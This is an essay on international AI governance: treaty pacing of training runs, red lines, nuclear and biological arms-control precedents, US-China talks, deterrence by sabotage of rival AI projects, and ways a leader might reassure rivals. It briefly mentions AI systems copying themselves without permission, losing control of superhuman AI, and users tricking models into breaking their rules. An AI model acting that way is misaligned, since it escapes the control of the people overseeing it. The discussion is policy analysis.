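Governments could agree to slow AI development without stopping it, for example by limiting how fast the largest training runs grow. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used for frontier training was growing four- to fivefold a year. If a treaty limited that growth to twofold, efficiency would still triple each year, so effective computing power would grow sixfold instead of about thirteenfold. Progress that used to take two years would take almost three. An agreement that limits only the size of training runs would therefore slow AI progress much less than it slows the growth in computing power.

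Builders would lose far less under pacing than under a halt, and sick people would wait less time for new medicines. But inspectors would still have to find the chips and check how they were used, and China would object to any schedule that kept it permanently behind. Japan accepted a smaller navy than Britain's or America's in a 1922 treaty, came to resent the limit, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

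Another option is to ban only specific dangers, or "red lines". In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on some by the end of 2026. Their suggestions included keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions and banning systems that can copy themselves without permission. Governments could agree on red lines more easily than on a general limit because they rarely want to do what red lines forbid. But compliance is hard to check, because electricity use doesn't show inspectors whether a general has handed a decision to a machine, and a developer may not know that a system can copy itself until after training it.

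Governments could also build superhuman AI together. A single internationally supervised project would do the dangerous work and share the results with every member, and nobody else would be allowed to try. This would remove the main reason to race. It might appeal to builders who want cures and growth, and even to patient Cosmists. Terrans would oppose it because its purpose would be to build what they want to prevent. Members would have to agree on who controls the finished system. A government could also copy the work and continue alone, so inspectors would have to look for secret projects, as they would under a halt. Scher and colleagues don't think joint development would be safe now, but they list a carefully monitored global project as a possible condition for ending the halt.

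Pacing is probably the best place to start. Governments would have to build the inspection system, and they could tighten the limits later if the evidence pointed to greater danger. A halt makes more sense if the danger is only a few years away, because there might not be time to tighten the limits.

### Lessons from nuclear and biological weapons

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines. Under the plan, no country could use its veto to escape punishment, and the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its own veto. Two weeks after Baruch's speech, the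 United States began testing atomic bombs in the Pacific. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Stalin might have refused any offer, since he was already building a bomb. But Baruch's plan would have required the weaker side to stop building and allow inspections while the stronger side kept its advantage. An AI agreement should have both sides act at the same time, for example by having America and China register their largest data centres on the same day. Whether to allow a veto is still unresolved. The draft gives both governments the veto that Baruch wanted to remove, which makes them more likely to sign but also more likely to get away with cheating.

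The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has done much better. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Many of them think the nuclear powers broke that promise. An AI treaty run by two countries would cause similar resentment unless the others received something reliable, such as guaranteed access to existing AI for their hospitals and schools.

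The treaty also shows that inspectors need to look beyond the sites a government declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones they had been inspecting. The IAEA then introduced stronger rules, though countries could choose whether to accept them. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The world survived that failure, but a single failure might end an AI ban. A country that already had a large data centre could exceed the training limit within hours.

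The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, partly because it feared they would expose its drug companies' secrets, and AI companies would object to inspections for the same reason.

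The convention should worry supporters of red lines, because a ban that nobody checks can give false confidence to the side that complies. It also suggests that the draft is right to offer whistleblowers asylum. But governments shouldn't rely on whistleblowers alone, since thousands of people kept the Soviet secret for more than a decade.

### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are discussing AI but not limits on it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing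 advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the new agreement.

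The meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and that their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

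Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on technology for China's AI industry, and Beijing threatened to retaliate. The restrictions may slow China down, but they also give it a stronger reason to make its own chips. Inspectors can trace a chip from TSMC much more easily than one from a Chinese factory that foreigners have never visited, so the restrictions may make a later agreement harder to check.

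Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route to their treaty, starting with joint declarations and research on verification. Later, the two governments would open secure channels, tell each other privately where their data centres are, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The 2026 talks have covered parts of these early steps. Advance notice of large training runs would be a sensible next step, because it wouldn't require either side to slow down and would give both some practice at checking the other's claims.

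The United Nations involves more countries but has less power. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither can make binding rules, and neither covers military AI. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and one other country voted against them. The panel could still be useful if it gave governments a shared account of the danger, since the United States and China are unlikely to trust each other's scientists. But the UN won't be able to negotiate a halt while the United States opposes global regulation.

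### What each side would have to give up

The United States would lose its lead in AI, many of its largest companies would lose much of their value, and it would have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. China would give up its chance to overtake the United States and would have to admit foreigners to sites it prefers to keep secret. The ban on better chips would also keep its manufacturers behind TSMC. Both governments would have to believe that losing a race, or winning one and then losing control of the machine, would be worse than accepting these terms.

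Builders would have to stop improving general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades, and would have good reason to fear that the halt would never end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years solving safety problems and agree that their methods would work on superhuman AI. But either the United States or China could veto any change, even if the scientists were satisfied. Builders would find the deal easier to accept if governments wrote down the required tests in advance and asked an independent panel to judge the results.

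Opponents would have to accept the AI that already exists and the chips that could train more capable AI. Destroying the chips and the factories would seem much safer to them, because a country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because existing AI is so useful. Strict Terrans would also have to accept that the halt could end. In return, they would get a halt with inspectors, which is far more than they have now.

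### How a failing agreement would first show

A country that cheated would probably leave traces in its records before anyone found a secret data centre. Inspectors should worry if a country has fewer registered chips than it bought, if it reports unusually many broken chips, if it reclassifies ordinary data centres as military sites, or if smugglers start paying more for chips.

A secret project can be detected when its scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried research on nuclear fission. He guessed that their governments were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. Under a research ban, AI researchers would publish less anyway, so inspectors would have to watch instead for well-known specialists who leave their new jobs and can't be reached for an interview.

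The treaty could also fail without any cheating. If models trained within the legal limits keep getting much better each year, the research ban isn't working and the limits are too high. The technical body would have to lower them, making it illegal for companies to do things they were allowed to do the year before. Their governments would be under pressure to reject the new limits.

The most dangerous sign would be if a member refused an inspection and the others did nothing. Each government would then prepare for the possibility that its rival was already racing to build superhuman AI, and might start its own secret project as a precaution.

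## Threatening force against a dangerous project

A government that wants to refuse an inspection might let the inspectors in anyway if it expected other countries to destroy the site otherwise. Supporters of such a threat hope nobody would have to carry it out. But the threat could push governments into the position of de Garis's Terrans, who attack because they think their last chance is passing.

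Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. He meant that states should enforce an agreement this way, not that individuals should attack companies. Researchers have since proposed one version of this idea that relies on a treaty and another that doesn't.

### With a treaty or without one

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets members take what Article XII calls "Protective Actions" when they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superhuman AI, even in a country that hasn't joined. These actions can include cyberattacks and military strikes. Except in an emergency, members must try sanctions and other milder measures first. They must use no more force than necessary, say publicly what activity they want stopped, and end the attack once that activity stops. They can't use the attack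 as an excuse to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a threat that states could make without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power could tolerate a rival's bid for superhuman AI, because the rival could use the AI to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it, in which case everyone might die. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would have little reason to start. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

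Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists but that governments need to maintain it. They describe a ladder of responses that starts with spying and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities, though they expect strikes would probably be unnecessary. They say each government should tell its rivals in advance what would provoke each step, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals check that a data centre is only serving ordinary customers. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They want it to give states a reason to accept inspections, and they think states would break any treaty not backed by a threat of force.

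Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on preparing for advanced AI, argues that threatening a country for breaking a well-defined safety standard is very different from attacking it because no standard exists (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). A government would know which rule it mustn't break under Article XII, whereas MAIM would let any one rival decide that a project had become intolerable.

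But Article XII would be much more useful against a third country than against the United States or China, because those two would run the agreement and both have nuclear weapons. It is also hard to believe that a government would keep a promise not to retaliate after an attack on its data centres.

### What makes the threat work

A threat of force will deter a project only if all of these are true:

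- The builders know which step would provoke an attack.
- Their rivals would see them take that step while there was still time to act.
- The rivals would dare to attack, and the attack would stop the project.
- The builders believe that stopping would spare them.

A threat can be weak even when each condition it depends on is likely to be met. Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 70 percent chance of noticing the project in time, a 70 percent chance of attacking if it does, and a 70 percent chance of succeeding if it attacks. The rival then has only a 34 percent chance (0.7³) of stopping the project. If finishing the project is worth 1 to the government and losing it to an attack is worth −*c*, the government can expect 0.66 − 0.34*c* from going ahead. The threat deters it only if *c* is above about 1.9, nearly twice the value of finishing. If each chance were 90 percent, *c* would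 need to be above only about 0.37.

Mutual assured destruction has an enormous *c* because the punishment is the loss of whole cities. A builder hit by sabotage might lose a few data centres and a year's work. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rivals could also threaten things unrelated to AI. That would make the threat more frightening, but also make an ordinary war more likely.

Their better reply is that a project has to survive every rival. With three rivals acting independently, each with a 34 percent chance of stopping it, the project would fail about 72 percent of the time. But more rivals also make it more likely that a harmless project will be attacked by mistake. If each rival had a 5 percent chance of attacking a harmless project, that project would face a 14 percent chance of attack.

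### A line that both sides can see

The most natural red line for MAIM is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. But companies can approach it gradually. AI already does some of this work, and nothing obvious happens when a laboratory goes from automating 80 percent of its research to 90 percent.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raised this problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a response written soon after the proposal appeared. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three, restates their objections, including that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

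David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty, argued in 2025 that the line would have to come well before the dangerous stage, because nobody knows how much time would be left after that stage began. The treaty draws such a line by limiting the number of arithmetic operations used in training. That number is a poor measure of danger, but two governments can at least agree on whether someone has exceeded the limit.

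Supporters of MAIM could answer that nuclear powers have lived with vague threats for decades. The United States, for example, has never said exactly what it would do if China invaded Taiwan. But only the response is unclear in that case, because everyone would notice an invasion. With AI, the two sides could also disagree about whether the event that triggers the threat had happened.

### Seeing the project in time

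Spies would probably learn a lot about a large AI project. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American work closely, and doubts that American projects will be secure enough to prevent it. It also says that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's methods will lead to superhuman AI. China could therefore see everything an American company was doing and still not recognise the danger until very late.

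A government can also believe in a threat that doesn't exist. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq because it mistakenly thought Iraq was still developing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *Promoting Stability* doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A similar mistake would be far worse against a country with nuclear weapons.

A government may also struggle to tell whether it has been attacked, and by whom. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a frightened government could blame a rival. If a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face had disabled a Chinese data centre, Beijing might well have taken it for American sabotage. The planned incident channel between the two governments would be very useful in such a crisis if each side believed the other's officials. Officials would be more believable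 if outside evaluators had access to the company's records.

### Stopping a project by force

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. One deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and could cost several hundred billion dollars. They conclude that a project big enough to produce superhuman AI couldn't hide from an attack or survive it.

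*Promoting Stability* replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both claims could be true, because destroying one huge data centre is much easier than destroying an industry. MAIM would therefore work best if each country's most advanced AI depended on a few enormous sites, and less well if companies could spread the work across many sites or if better algorithms made small sites enough.

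Cyberattacks would be less provocative, but they might not achieve enough. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed perhaps a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and went on to install many more. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticize MAIM in "Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work" (2025). Rendall and colleagues cite them in arguing that it's hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect many leaders to dismiss superhuman AI as science fiction.

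Even so, Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think the country might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

The two camps also give governments opposite advice. MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that a foreign attack would achieve less and be less tempting. But China would also lose some of its power to stop an American project, and might feel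 it had to act before the defences were ready.

### Sparing a country that stops

A threat works badly on a government that expects an attack whatever it does. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Without these promises, Khrushchev would have had much less reason to back down. The crisis still nearly escalated, because American warships harassed a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

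Libya's experience, however, could convince other governments that disarming is dangerous. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of NATO air power. NATO intervened because of Gaddafi's attacks on his own people, not because of his old nuclear programme, but North Korea said at the time that Libya had been tricked into disarming.

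Article XII deals with ending an attack better than MAIM does, because it requires the attacker to state what would end it. MAIM has no such requirement, and a country that cancelled its project would still have the chips and the researchers, so a nervous rival could always find a reason to keep attacking.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect a country?

Governments would have less reason to attack a rival's AI project if their nuclear weapons could protect them from whatever it produced. Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons could do this. He points to North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy but is fairly safe from invasion because it could destroy foreign cities. Even a rival made enormously rich by AI couldn't safely conquer such a country.

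To escape this, the rival would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or block every one that was launched. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible. If an attacker had to destroy 200 weapons, and each attempt independently had a 99 percent chance of success, it would destroy them all only about 13 percent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). The attacker also couldn't rehearse under real conditions, so its chance of success would be hard to estimate, even with a brilliant machine. The enemy could add decoys, move its weapons around and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would fail if the enemy found another way to deliver its bombs.

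Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker. This is usually reassuring, because a country cares more about its own survival than its enemies care about conquering it. It's much less reassuring in a dispute over superhuman AI, because both governments might believe their survival is at stake and keep accepting more risk.

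Rendall and colleagues think Fearon is too quick to assume limits on what superhuman AI could do. They suggest that people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, makes the more practical objection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail could still attack.

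Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI that threatens people on its own. His argument therefore addresses the fear of domination by a rival but not the fear of extinction. A government that expected its rival to lose control of the AI would still want to stop the project, however safe its own missiles were.

### When governments might attack

The most relevant forecast is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by two other RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025). They considered three scenarios in which AI that matches humans at most tasks might lead to a preventive war, and judged the probability of war to be low. But they thought a country was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on such AI than to stop someone else from getting one.

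This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on the countries that are behind to attack the leader. If they probably wouldn't attack, the leader has less to fear and may carry on. The greater danger would come later, when the leader has the technology and wants to stop others from catching up. A country that foresaw this would have a stronger reason to act early, like the Terrans in the earlier example, who attack because they expect to be powerless in ten years. So a leader that wants to avoid an attack needs to convince its rivals that it won't use its lead against them.

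The newsletter Import AI uses the RAND research to describe a dilemma for government advisers. If advisers convince leaders that AI will soon transform the balance of power, the leaders may take safety more seriously, but they may also become more willing to attack. Keeping leaders ignorant would be worse, because they might find out suddenly during a crisis. Advisers could reduce the danger by explaining how uncertain any decisive advantage is and the consequences of a failed attack.

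China might also not want to attack. Mueller suggests it could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work and then copy it, in which case bombing their data centres would be self-defeating. AI may be most likely to contribute to a war through Taiwan and its chip factories. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. If a war started for other reasons, each side might also attack the other's data centres.

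### What happened after strikes on nuclear programmes

Governments have used force several times to stop a rival from acquiring nuclear weapons. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building with French help. Israel's defenders say the raid worked, because Iraq still had no bomb ten years later.

The raid probably delayed one route to a bomb while making Iraq more determined to find another. In a 2011 article based on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, without a well-organised effort to do so. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff. It was close to success when inspectors discovered it after the 1991 Gulf War and dismantled much of what the war's bombing had missed.

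Israel had more success in Syria, where it destroyed a secret reactor in September 2007. Syria never rebuilt it, though civil war broke out less than four years later. Israel said nothing publicly about the raid for over a decade, which helped President Assad avoid retaliating without looking weak. Although a public warning can help deter a project, staying silent after an attack may help prevent a war.

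The strikes on Iran show that bombing a project can delay it but also make it harder to monitor. In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The attack began two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said it was closer to two years. Before the strikes, the IAEA had estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Within weeks, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was. In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

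In a 2010 paper, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined every case they could find between 1942 and 2000 in which a government attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that governments were more likely to attack or consider it if they had recently fought the other country, if it was very autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policies were very different. The chances of military success and the danger of retaliation seemed to matter much less. In a 2011 paper, they found that some attacks had delayed the target's nuclear programme, but they doubted that future attackers would find such favourable conditions.

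The 2010 finding is worrying because it suggests that fear can outweigh practical objections. But none of these targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Governments were more careful when the target was a great power. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against an attack, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have not fought a nuclear war.

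An attack on an AI project would probably have similar effects. It could destroy chips that take years to replace, but the researchers would keep their knowledge, and copies of the model might survive elsewhere. The government would then have a strong reason to expel inspectors and rebuild in secret. The delay would be useful if the two sides used it to negotiate, but the attack would make negotiating much harder. Force therefore makes the most sense against a small project in a country that can't easily rebuild, and the least sense between the United States and China.

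### Data centres in recent wars

Data centres are already military targets. Microsoft reported that one of Russia's first missile attacks in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine hit a Ukrainian government data centre. The damage did little to disrupt the government's work, because Ukraine had started moving its data to computers abroad.

In March 2026, during the war that followed the second attack on Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Customers across the region lost services. The buildings provided general computing, and nobody has shown that the attackers were trying to stop the development of superhuman AI.

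These attacks make it easier to imagine a strike on an AI project, and they show that companies can't count on staying out of a war. But they happened in wars that had already begun for other reasons, so we can't tell from them whether a government would start a war with a nuclear power over a data centre.

### The law on preventive force

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's permission. Many lawyers also accept a right to strike first when an attack is imminent. Mueller notes that such a pre-emptive war may be legal, but that a war to stop a more distant danger usually isn't. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid on Osirak.

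Training an AI is not an armed attack, so a strike on a data centre doing it would almost certainly be illegal without the UN Security Council's permission, which the United States and China can each veto. Members of the draft treaty could consent in advance to Protective Actions on their own territory, but they couldn't consent on behalf of a country that never joined. If the draft treaty conflicted with the UN Charter, the Charter would take priority. Governments sometimes break this law, but an attacker with a weak legal case would find it harder to keep its allies and to convince its victim that the attack had a limited aim.

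### Signs that deterrence is becoming a crisis

A standoff that has been stable for years could become dangerous within weeks. Governments should treat these as warnings:

- A leader says that a rival's project must stop by a certain date, or officials start to talk about a closing window.
- A country moves its most advanced AI work into military bases or underground sites, especially if it also turns inspectors away.
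- A government blames a rival for a failure at a data centre before anyone has investigated, or stops answering the incident channel.
- Generals say that a rival's AI could soon find or disable their nuclear weapons, and put those weapons on higher alert.
- The country in the lead begins to talk about making sure that nobody else ever catches up.
- Sabotage continues after a project has stopped, so that the victim sees no benefit in having given way.
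- Any of these happens during a confrontation over Taiwan, when both militaries are already preparing to fight.

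## Reassuring rivals who fear being overpowered

A government that is behind in AI has less reason to attack the leader if it doesn't expect the leader to crush it later. So even without a treaty, the leader can make itself safer by limiting what it could do with its lead. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists reassurance as one of three ways to prevent an attack on an AI project, along with protecting the project and threatening retaliation.

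In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give a detailed account of how the United States could reassure its rivals. They define "trampling" as using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to trample rivals even when AI would make it easy. Slowing down or keeping rivals level doesn't count as restraint, because either would prevent the advantage from arising. Patell and Guest claim only that governments should consider restraint, not that it is better than these options.

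Some Americans would object to making concessions to China. Patell and Guest reply that concessions would benefit the United States, since a war with China would be terrible even if America won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace with the Soviet Union rather than to win a nuclear war.

### What makes a promise believable

In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have been very reluctant to give these up. NATO could watch the tanks leave, and would have noticed if they came back.

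Gorbachev's promise was hard to fake, visible to his rivals and slow to reverse. A promise about AI also has to hold after the side that made it becomes much stronger. Gorbachev's didn't have to, because the Soviet Union was in decline. Ukraine's experience is less encouraging. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The agreement set no penalty for breaking that promise, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

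Spending a lot of money doesn't prove that a government is peaceful. Suppose the United States would lose 2 in a war, and trampling China would be worth 10 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 2 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 12, because peace would also give it the chance to trample China later. It would therefore match any payment the restrained government was willing to make, and China couldn't tell from the payment which kind of government it faced. Patell and Guest show that this problem applies to any cost a government pays regardless of what it does later.

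A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise can reassure a rival. In this example, a penalty of 10 or more would make even an aggressive government keep its word, so China wouldn't need to know whether the government was aggressive. But dominating the world might be worth far more than any ordinary penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

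A sincere government can also lose an election, or become more ambitious as its power grows. Suppose being overpowered would be ten times as bad for China as fighting a war to prevent it. In Patell and Guest's model, China would then attack if it saw more than a 10 percent chance that America would turn aggressive, even if it completely trusted the current president.

This assumes that China is sure America will get a decisive advantage. If China has doubts, it is much easier to reassure. Suppose it sees a 40 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that America would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that America would then use it to trample China. The overall risk is 12 percent, just enough to justify an attack. If American promises cut the last figure from 50 to 40 percent, the overall risk falls to 9.6 percent, which is too low to justify an attack. Patell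 and Guest think such doubt is more realistic than certainty. The promises may also need to last only until China catches up.

### Measures the United States could take

Patell and Guest doubt that any measure available now would be enough alone, but they think several together might be. The last three measures in the table depend on technology or arrangements that don't exist yet.

| Measure | How well it might reassure rivals | Main cost or drawback |
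|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Weak alone, but helps in negotiating stronger measures | Talk is cheap, so rivals discount it |
| Training AI to respect other countries' sovereignty | A useful signal, but not a guarantee | Nobody can yet make AI follow such rules reliably |
| Chips that block dangerous abilities | Stronger, if they work | May take years to develop, and ordinary research could still produce weapons |
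| Appointing leaders with a record of restraint | Weak alone | Leaders leave office or change |
| Published rules for government use of AI | Adds a little to the cost of breaking a promise | Officials could change the rules |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | Some value | May suggest that new AI weapons are close |
| More power for Congress over first strikes | Raises the political cost of an attack | Hard to pass and easy to write badly |
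| Valuables held by a third party | Promising if the stake is large enough | A large enough stake may be politically impossible |
| Weapons that can't strike first | Very strong if they make up most of the arsenal | Enemies might trick them into not firing |
| Automatic penalties for a first strike | Strong if rivals trust the trigger | A false alarm could be disastrous |

AI companies already write documents describing how their systems should behave, and train the systems to follow them. If these documents required respect for other countries' sovereignty, an AI might refuse to plan a conquest even if a general ordered it to. But users can often trick AI systems into breaking their rules, and anyone with a full copy of a model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. China would also have to make sure that America had no secret model without the rule. Even a model that followed the rule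 might help engineers build a successor without it.

Giving Congress more control would be technically easier. The Constitution gives it the power to declare war, but presidents often use force without its approval. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya didn't count as "hostilities", and the Trump administration said it didn't need approval to bomb Iran in 2025. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent retaliation. It would have to write the law carefully, because an attack by AI might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

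The third-party arrangement would work like a deposit. The United States would hand over something valuable and lose it if it broke its promise not to overpower others. If it got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest permanently keeping a large number of American chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. Americans could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But losing the chips might matter little to a country with superhuman AI.

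Weapons could also have built-in limits. For example, a missile might disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. This would be easier to agree on than a missile that fires only after an enemy attack, because both sides would look for ways to fool the second missile's sensors. Penalties could be automatic too, and might cut the power to American military data centres if the United States struck first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a member complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025 and the sanctions came back, though Iran was far too weak to prevent it.

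The United States is very unlikely to accept the last three measures today, as Patell and Guest admit. The other measures could backfire. If the United States dropped one just as its lead was growing, rivals would take that as a warning, so it should promise only what it expects to keep.

The follower can make promises too. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes that America and China each formally commit not to attack the other's AI projects. He thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he would combine them with greater openness, better defences, and enough investment to keep America from falling far behind.

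Companies can undermine these reassurances. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military experts saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power, although a private company had built it. If an AI executive boasts that his company will help America dominate the world, Chinese officials may believe him over American diplomats.

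### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of its rivals in AI. With a two-year lead, he said, a country could spend a year making its AI safe, which it couldn't do with a lead of two months. It could also offer its rivals a place in an international safety system while it was strong enough to get them to accept. A large enough lead might even persuade them that challenging it was hopeless.

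Aschenbrenner also feared that an autocracy with superhuman AI could watch and control its people so well that nobody could ever overthrow it. Democracies might not get a second chance if they slowed down and China didn't. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, accept that this fear is reasonable.

Sarah Kreps argues that developing AI faster could prevent a war. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the editors report that she thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AI matches human abilities, when governments can't tell what their rivals' systems can do. A faster and more open race would shorten that period and give both sides a clearer view of the risks. More advanced AI might then help governments predict each other's behaviour and avoid misunderstandings.

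This argument depends heavily on the race being open. Brundage replies in the same collection that competitors already cut corners on safety, and the editors ask whether competition would also make governments more secretive. A fast, secret race would leave governments just as confused and give them less time to correct their mistakes.

Even a government that takes extinction seriously might decide to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks that building superhuman AI carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. If the United States doesn't build it, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which the United States considers just as bad as losing control. Racing then looks like the safer choice.

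### The case for holding back

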